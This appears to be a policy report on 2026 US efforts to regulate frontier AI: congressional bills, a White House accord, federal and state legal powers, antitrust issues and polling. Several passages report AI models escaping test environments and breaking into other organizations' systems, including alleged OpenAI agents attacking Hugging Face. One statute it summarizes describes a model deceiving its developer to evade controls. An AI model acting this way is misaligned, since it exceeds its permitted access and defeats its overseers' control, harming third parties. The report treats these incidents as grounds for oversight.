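| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced in September |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills that were new or revised in early December. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before public release and also before internal use, which ordinary pre-release approval misses. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would leave the testing to independent organizations. The government would then need to hire fewer specialists, who are scarce, but someone would have to make sure that the testers did not depend on the companies they examined.

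Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI could cap the pace of AI development and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight," which Hashim and colleagues interpret as enough to ban fully automated AI research. In November, Representative Casar called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, so he and the Act's sponsors want some of the same things. The choice between a direct ban by Congress and rules issued by CAISI is partly about who defines recursive self-improvement. Congress would have to write the definition into the statute and amend it when it goes out of date. CAISI could revise its rules much faster, but it could also decide never to issue any.

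A bill passed over Trump's veto would have a serious weakness, because his own Commerce Department would run the new system until January 2029. A secretary who shared his views could choose not to use the power to block models. Sponsors could reduce the problem by writing duties that take effect without a decision by the secretary, setting deadlines that courts can enforce, or letting injured people sue. The SAFE AI Act would do some of this by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and courts could hear those cases even if the administration opposed the law.

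The act's other weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If training efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 15 in that time (6^1.5 ≈ 14.7). A new agency needs time to hire staff and write rules, but Congress could put simple duties such as incident reporting into force first.

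Of those three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. Representative Jay Obernolte co-led the original FRONTIER Act and had worked with Trahan on the Great American AI Act, another House AI proposal. He has not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan has said they are still talking. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Many AI safety advocates want those laws left in place, but overriding them is what Republicans would most obviously ask for in return for their votes.

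The Senate draft would override state AI laws, and its negotiators came closer to a coalition that could end debate. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks. The draft would require companies to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. These terms come from a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Stan notes that no text had been published by mid-September.

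The negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government would have and who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The strength of the duty depends on these details, because a company that chooses and runs its own tests has considerable control over whether the government sees a reason to block its model.

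The approaching midterm elections made it harder to pass a law. On September 15, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The same day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) described consensus as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. A day later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone. By September 29, the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

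The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much further from 60 votes. It calls for rules requiring companies to submit plans to a new department before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it publicly, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Even some natural allies hesitated. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach."

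Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence, but the domestic pause would not depend on them. A treaty would also need a separate two-thirds vote in the Senate. For now, the bill is probably more useful for widening the debate, since a licensing bill looks moderate by comparison.

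### What the White House wants

Trump describes AI as a race that one country will win. At the United Nations General Assembly in September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead, Roll Call reports. A week later he promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

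Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to come in and examine models because they are so complex, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. The White House's own legislative proposal would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents (*White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

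The race argument is much weaker against a short review than against a long pause, especially if the American lead is as large as Trump claims. A supporter of his position could answer that short reviews tend to grow longer, or that each delay slows the next model. Congress could address the first objection by letting a model go ahead automatically if the regulator missed its deadline. The second is harder to dismiss now that companies use their models to build the next ones, although a rule that applied only to public release would not restrict that internal use.

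Relying on the police and intelligence agencies makes sense when a person uses AI to commit a crime, but less sense for the incidents of 2026, which involved no outside criminal. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond the limits of a test. Prosecutors or injured parties might still pursue the companies, but only after a model had gone beyond the test's limits.

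The administration accepts some government restrictions on AI companies, as its export controls on Anthropic in June showed. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as, in effect, formalizing the approval system the administration already operates. A statute would give that system a firmer legal basis, but it would probably also add published standards, deadlines and appeals. A president who can already get companies to hold back models by asking has little reason to want those constraints. This may be as much of an obstacle as Trump's dislike of regulation, although he has not given it as a reason.

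### The September accord

The administration's alternative to a statute is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up what Mascellino describes as four layers of control.

A company's internal controls should monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and deployment. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking into systems. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems, and an independent outside auditor should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the company's board should receive reports from the people running the controls, the internal team and the auditor, and make sure the company acts on them.

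This structure is sensible and resembles how large companies and banks check their own finances. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the commitment in many ways a positive step toward a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The commitment has also moved faster than legislation would, with its first deadlines about three months after signing, compared with 18 months after enactment for most of the SAFE AI Act.

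Those deadlines came from the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). By December 31, when the auditors are due, each company is also to have an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

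The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore a damning audit without breaking any law. Making it binding would take more than adding a fine, because the accord leaves out most of what an enforcer would need. Its four layers require a company to have controls and check them, but they set no level of danger at which the company must stop. The company also picks its own auditor. To turn the accord into law, Congress would have to specify who qualifies as an auditor, what standard the auditor applies, when the report is due and which official receives it. Congress would also have to give that official the power to stop a release.

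The accord allows that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start," while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also called it a start. If the companies meet the deadlines, Congress would have working audits to copy, but Sacks and others would have a stronger argument that no law is needed.

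### What would have to change

Winning more seats would help Democrats much more with the filibuster than with the veto. Four more senators would bring the party to the 60 needed to end a filibuster. To override a veto without any Republican votes, it would need 11 more senators and 31 more representatives. The next chance to win these seats is November 2028, when only about a third of the Senate is up for election. The winners would take their seats less than three weeks before Trump leaves office.

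Changing the Senate's rules is easier than winning more seats. Ending debate on a formal rule change takes two-thirds of the senators voting, but a majority can reinterpret the existing rules, as Democrats did for most nominations in 2013 and Republicans did for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. Democrats would need 51 of their 56 votes, because Vance would break a tie against them. With Trump in office, though, they would give up a protection they may want in a future minority without getting an AI law. The change makes more sense under a president who would sign the bill.

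Budget reconciliation already lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by a simple majority rather than 60 votes, but it excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A licensing system would almost certainly be excluded. A tax on the computing used to train large models might qualify, and would slow development a little if it were high enough, but the president could still veto it.

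Changing the committees would help less. The proposed Senate committee on AI could bring expertise together and reduce fights over jurisdiction, but it would give its chair the power Cruz has had over AI bills, and Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January anyway. Newsweek reports that members of Congress have also formed a bipartisan AI caucus. The caucus cannot approve or block legislation, but it could help sponsors find the four Republican senators they need.

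Sponsors could instead attach AI provisions to the annual defense bill, so that Trump would have to veto the whole bill to block them. This works best for provisions with an obvious connection to defense, such as controls on advanced chips, but even those can fail. In 2025 the Senate's version of the bill would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but negotiators removed the requirement from the final text. A full licensing system would be a much larger addition, and leaders of both parties would have to agree to it.

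A change in the president's position would therefore make the most difference. It would cut the Republican votes needed from 11 senators and 31 representatives to four senators. The bill most likely to change his position would resemble the stalled Senate draft, with the accord's audits made mandatory, a narrow power to block models, a right to go to court and some limit on state laws. Trump could present it as his own accord written into law. Many Democrats would dislike the limit on state laws, and the bill would need another Republican senator for each Democratic senator it lost over that limit.

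If Trump does not change his mind and Congress cannot override him, the next opportunity comes when his successor takes office in January 2029. Even if the new president signed the SAFE AI Act that month, most of its provisions would not take effect until July 2030.

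## Powers American governments already hold and the legal limits on them

Without a new act of Congress, federal officials can cut off foreign access to an AI model, demand information from its developer and punish the developer for misleading customers. No existing statute clearly lets them cap training or require approval before a release inside the United States. State legislatures have wider powers because they don't need permission from Congress to regulate business within their borders. However, the laws they have passed on frontier models mostly require disclosure.

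### What federal officials can do now

The strongest existing power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a license to send chips, software or technical information abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Congress exempted decisions under the act from most of the usual judicial review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

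The act can cover model weights (the parameters of a trained model) as well as chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration dropped that rule four months later. Its own export controls on Mythos and Fable cut off Americans as well as foreigners, probably because a developer cannot easily check every user's nationality.

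Export controls still leave large gaps. They generally do not cover software already published for anyone to download, and they do not restrict training. They would not apply to a company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and let only its American employees use it, because the company would not be exporting anything.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure military supplies. The act lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets the government demand information from industry, a power Biden used in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. A later president could restore the reporting rule quickly, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant parts of the act.

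A cap on training would be much harder to justify under this act, even if an administration called it an allocation of chips. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without serious disruption. Supporters of a cap think too much computing is going into AI, which is a different problem from a military shortage.

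The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The emergency must involve a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, so the act suits a ban on Chinese AI services better than a limit on OpenAI. Even that ban might fail, because the act exempts "informational materials," and federal judges cited that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs, another sign that judges will not read its general wording broadly.

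The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against American developers directly under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives.

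The FTC usually acts after something has gone wrong, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5. But its settlements can be severe. In 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete models built from customers' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. A settlement requiring a developer to withhold certain models until an outside assessor approved them would be a binding limit on that developer. To get one, the FTC would need a plausible case that the company had misled or injured consumers, and it would struggle to prove deception by a company that warned everyone about its models' dangers.

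A president cannot fill the remaining gaps by decree. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

### Constitutional objections to a stronger law

Developers would probably challenge a strict limit as a restriction on speech. The most useful precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. A federal appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied the same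 standard in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it upheld a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it.

A cap on training compute fits this reasoning well, since it restricts the use of chips regardless of the resulting model's output. Pre-release approval is more vulnerable because, if a model's answers are protected speech, requiring approval looks like censorship in advance, which courts distrust more than almost any other restriction. The law is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Users may still have a right to receive that output, whether or not it counts as the model's or developer's speech. An approval rule would be safest if examiners tested only for abilities such as breaking into computers, and never for the opinions in a model's output.

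Disclosure laws can raise speech problems too. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. A requirement to report whether a model can help make a weapon is easier to defend because the company would be disclosing technical findings rather than its position on a political controversy.

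The major questions doctrine mainly constrains officials who read old statutes broadly to claim new powers. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. The Court found that the Clean Air Act did not clearly authorize the Environmental Protection Agency to shift electricity generation away from coal. A cap on AI training under the Defense Production Act would probably fail for the same reason. Congress can avoid this problem by passing a statute that explicitly grants the power.

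Even under a new statute, judges would not have to accept an agency's interpretation of unclear terms. They deferred to reasonable interpretations for 40 years, until the Supreme Court ended the practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). If Congress told CAISI to regulate "frontier models" without defining them, a judge would decide which models qualified. But the Court also recognized in *Loper Bright* that Congress can expressly give an agency discretion, in which case courts check whether the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. An agency allowed to move a threshold between two numbers set by Congress would have a strong legal position. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) also supports this kind of delegation, because the Court rejected a claim that Congress had given away too much of its own power, finding that the statute gave the agency adequate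 guidance.

Companies could also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying. Under *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), the leading case on rules that reduce the value of property without seizing it, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor and the character of the government's action. A developer's losses could run to billions of dollars, but a company that has publicly warned of catastrophe from its own technology would struggle to argue that it never expected regulation. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that people had acquired legally, without requiring compensation.

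A takings claim is stronger if the government seizes a model or orders its destruction. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban possession of some existing systems, so it is more open to such a claim than a rule on future training. Inspections raise a related problem because they could reveal trade secrets, which are property. But in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court found no taking where a pesticide maker had submitted data to get permission to sell its product, knowing how the government could use it. A company that wins a takings case usually gets compensation rather than a ruling striking down the law, but the amount could be large enough to make a government back down.

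A statute drafted with these cases in mind would give a named official the power to stop training or release, and would define dangerous abilities by what a model can do. The official might have 30 days to decide, and would have to give reasons for any refusal and defend it promptly before a judge. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Developers could store models they were not allowed to release, and officials would have to keep the developers' secrets. The government would seek the largest fines in court, because *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) entitles defendants to a jury in some civil penalty cases. It would also need good evidence of the danger, which Congress could help provide by holding hearings and putting the results in the record.

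### What California and New York require

States have a general power to protect public health and safety, so a state legislature could in principle already require approval before an AI model is released. California, New York and Illinois, the three states that regulate frontier models, do not require this.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the Illinois law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The table compares the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

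| Duty or penalty | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly | The same, described "in detail" |
| Report on each new frontier model | At or before release, with a summary of risk assessments | The same |
| Risks from internal use | Summaries to the state every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
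| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | The same |
| Registration | None | Every two years, with a share of the regulator's costs |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation for safety staff | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

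Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties in California, and New York also rules out private lawsuits under its act. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's sales, and for the leading developers the share is far smaller. New York also forbids large developers to build, deploy or operate frontier models in the state without a current registration. This requirement resembles a license, but the regulator cannot refuse registration on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any money owed.

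Both laws require a company to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promises to withhold any model that crosses a certain danger level and then releases one, the state can fine it, which makes a voluntary commitment binding. But the company can change the promise. It has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. A company with a strict framework therefore takes on more legal risk than a company with a lax one, unless the regulator finds other ways to get companies to strengthen their frameworks. New York's regulator can at least add reporting requirements without new legislation.

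The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. An escape that hurts nobody counts if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition could therefore exclude many near misses, the incidents regulators would most like to learn from.

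In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under older and broader laws, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had deliberately left out safeguards during testing and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

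If Attorney General Rob Bonta wins, a judge could order OpenAI not to run such tests without adequate containment. That would be a stricter limit than anything in SB 53, but it would apply to only one company and might take years of litigation. A coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on November 12 to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). That suit looks much less likely to succeed, because judges normally order a company to stop a particular unlawful act and would expect a legislature to decide whether to freeze a whole industry.

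New York is preparing to enforce its RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and a separate state office has opened registration.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress has so far declined to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and supporters then failed to get preemption into that year's defense bill. Later proposals have not become law either, including a June 2026 House draft described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

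On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also asked the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to look for ways to override state rules.

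The order does not invalidate any state law, because a president's instructions to his own departments are not the kind of federal law that overrides state law under the Constitution. An agency can preempt state law only with power from Congress. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state internet rules in an area where it had given up its own authority to regulate. The privacy group EPIC has contested each federal move since the order on the ground that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC seems right about presidents, but its claim about agencies is too broad, since Congress could give an agency the power to preempt those laws.

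The Justice Department's task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. This is difficult while there is no comprehensive federal AI law. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case. The order did not stop California's frontier law from taking effect on time, or New York from opening registration eleven months later. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

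The federal government could also weaken SB 53 through its contracts, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract with a frontier developer. An administration that buys models from all the leading companies could, for example, write terms that forbid them to disclose certain incidents. The rest of the act would still apply to those companies.

### Companies based in other states

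New York's act covers models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, wherever the developer has its offices. A state can usually set conditions on what companies sell to its residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farms in other states raise nearly all the pigs. The producers complained that they would have to change their methods nationwide, but the Court held that this alone did not make the law unconstitutional.

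Like the pork producers, AI companies would find it expensive to maintain a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can set the standard for the country. A developer could refuse to sell in that state, but few would want to lose California or New York. California also has the simpler power to regulate what companies do within the state, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

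This reach has limits. A state may not favor its own companies over outsiders, and a court can strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. A state also cannot directly control business that takes place wholly elsewhere. If a company trained a model in Texas and used it only there, New York could do little about it, even if the model's escape would endanger New Yorkers. If a state strictly capped training, companies might move their data centers elsewhere. States cannot make treaties, so California could not bargain with China for a matching limit.

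### When competitors agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an antitrust law from 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An AI company is free to slow its own work, but if it agrees with its rivals to slow down together, a court could treat the deal like an agreement to limit output, because customers may get worse products than competition would have given them. Courts automatically condemn the most obvious violations and judge other agreements under the "rule of reason," which weighs harm to competition against benefits to it. Executives can go to prison for serious violations, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses.

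A good motive is a weak defense to an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a professional rule against competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger and left any such exception to Congress. In a 1969 case closer to the situation of AI companies, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. AI companies that agreed to hold back a product they consider risky would have a more sympathetic case than the carmakers did, but they would still be rivals agreeing to delay a technology.

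Four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on September 18, 2026, six days after the companies' leaders publicly backed an AI slowdown (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that a slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable. The complaint draws on the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Relying on those statements may be its weakness, because executives who endorse the same idea on the same day have not necessarily agreed to do anything. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement and not just similar behavior.

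The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They could hardly argue otherwise, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), even when competitors want a law that reduces competition. The leading developers can therefore jointly ask Congress to impose a cap on all of them, but they run a serious antitrust risk if they privately agree to observe the same cap.

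The companies disagree about how much legal protection they need. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that his company did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to begin. Both can be right, depending on what the companies discuss. Sharing test methods or warnings about a vulnerability is fairly safe legally. The common limits on pretraining loss that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed in November would be much riskier, because every participant would promise not to build a better model.

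An antitrust exemption from Congress would solve the problem, but few people support one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, according to Huamani. When companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, and one noted that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

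Many of those experts preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a proposed agreement. A letter is quick and easy to withdraw, but it does not stop private lawsuits. If 50 million subscribers persuaded a court that a slowdown had cost each of them $1 a month, a year's damages would be $600 million, or $1.8 billion after tripling.

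Government supervision offers companies better protection from federal antitrust law. Under *Parker v. Brown* (1943) and later cases, they are immune if a state clearly adopts a policy of restricting competition and actively supervises how they carry it out. California could therefore authorize a common limit on AI development and have officials review each decision made under it. The companies would not be immune if the state merely approved their plan and left them to run it.

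Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defense, and it gives participants a defense against antitrust suits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up one such agreement in 2020 so that medical suppliers could work together during the pandemic. Unlike most of the act, this section doesn't expire. It would suit an agreement to pace AI development that had a plausible link to national defense, such as one to hold back models that could attack power grids. The attorney general would first have to find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The Trump administration has shown no wish to help. If a law set the limit, companies wouldn't need these protections because they wouldn't need an agreement.

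## Public opinion, money and the AI companies

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to regulate it more, but Congress has not passed a limit. The 2026 elections only partly support the common explanation that AI companies are better organized than the public. AI money went to both sides of the argument and mostly failed in close races, while voters organized, mainly against data centers.

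### Why small groups often beat large ones

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake tend to organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A law that helps a whole group also helps the members who did nothing to get it passed, so each member has a reason to leave the work to others. That reason gets stronger as the group grows, because each member's share of the benefit shrinks while contributing takes just as much time and money.

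Suppose, with invented numbers, that a limit on AI would be worth $100 to each of 200 million adults and would cost five companies $2 billion each, and that every $10 million of political spending changes the chance of passage by one percentage point. A company that spends $10 million against the limit saves $20 million on average. A citizen who gives $100 in favor of it gains about a thousandth of a cent on average. Companies therefore have a financial reason to spend and citizens don't, so the public loses even though its total stake of $20 billion is twice the companies'.

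Olson allowed for exceptions. In a group he called "privileged", one member may gain so much that it pays for the whole effort. A large group can also contain small ones with a lot at stake, such as people who live near a planned data center. These residents have organized effectively. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) counts dozens of AI projects, worth billions of dollars, that local opposition has blocked or delayed.

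The AI industry fits Olson's theory less well because it is divided. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety rules, whereas Olson would expect the companies facing a limit to fight it together.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pollsters have asked about the speed of AI development, regulation and a pause, and the answers depend somewhat on the question. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey are from early 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* covers August, and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful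 AI systems has broad support* and a Fox News survey described in Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025) are both from 2025 and asked more directly about trade-offs.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 17–23, 2026; US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February 17–March 20, 2026; 1,330 adult citizens | How much has the government done to regulate AI? | 65% too little |
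| Rutgers | August 2026; Americans | Strict regulation because of the risks, or minimal regulation to promote innovation? | 59% strict, 25% minimal |
| AP-NORC (Labow) | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Verasight | July 30–August 4, 2025; 1,509 adults | A temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until regulations are stronger? | 67% in favor, 16% opposed |
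| Fox News (Balara) | December 2025; registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and a slim majority of Republicans (54%) said AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority, and nearly as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half gave competition with China that much importance (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

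The share of people who think AI is moving too fast hardly changed between February and September, despite alarming incidents and warnings during that time. The two polls are only roughly comparable, because 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and almost nobody in the AP-NORC poll was. Still, the results suggest that most people who were going to worry about the pace of AI already did by February.

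Support for a ban is harder to judge. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits, found just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Such a pause could last indefinitely, so the two results are hard to reconcile. Many respondents probably have no settled view on how far a limit should go. The wording of the Verasight question also makes a pause sound attractive by attributing it to "some experts" and calling it temporary, without mentioning any drawbacks.

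Support for AI rules remains high when pollsters mention a drawback. Gallup found that 80% of adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9% would choose faster development even if that meant fewer rules. But the question did not specify the rules, so a senator could vote against any particular bill and still claim to agree with the 80%.

### Opinions that change votes

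Politicians care about an issue's salience, meaning whether it changes how people vote, as well as how many people are on each side. A state might have 600,000 voters who favor a limit and 300,000 who oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 5% of the opponents would switch their votes over the issue, a senator who backs the limit would gain 6,000 votes and lose 15,000.

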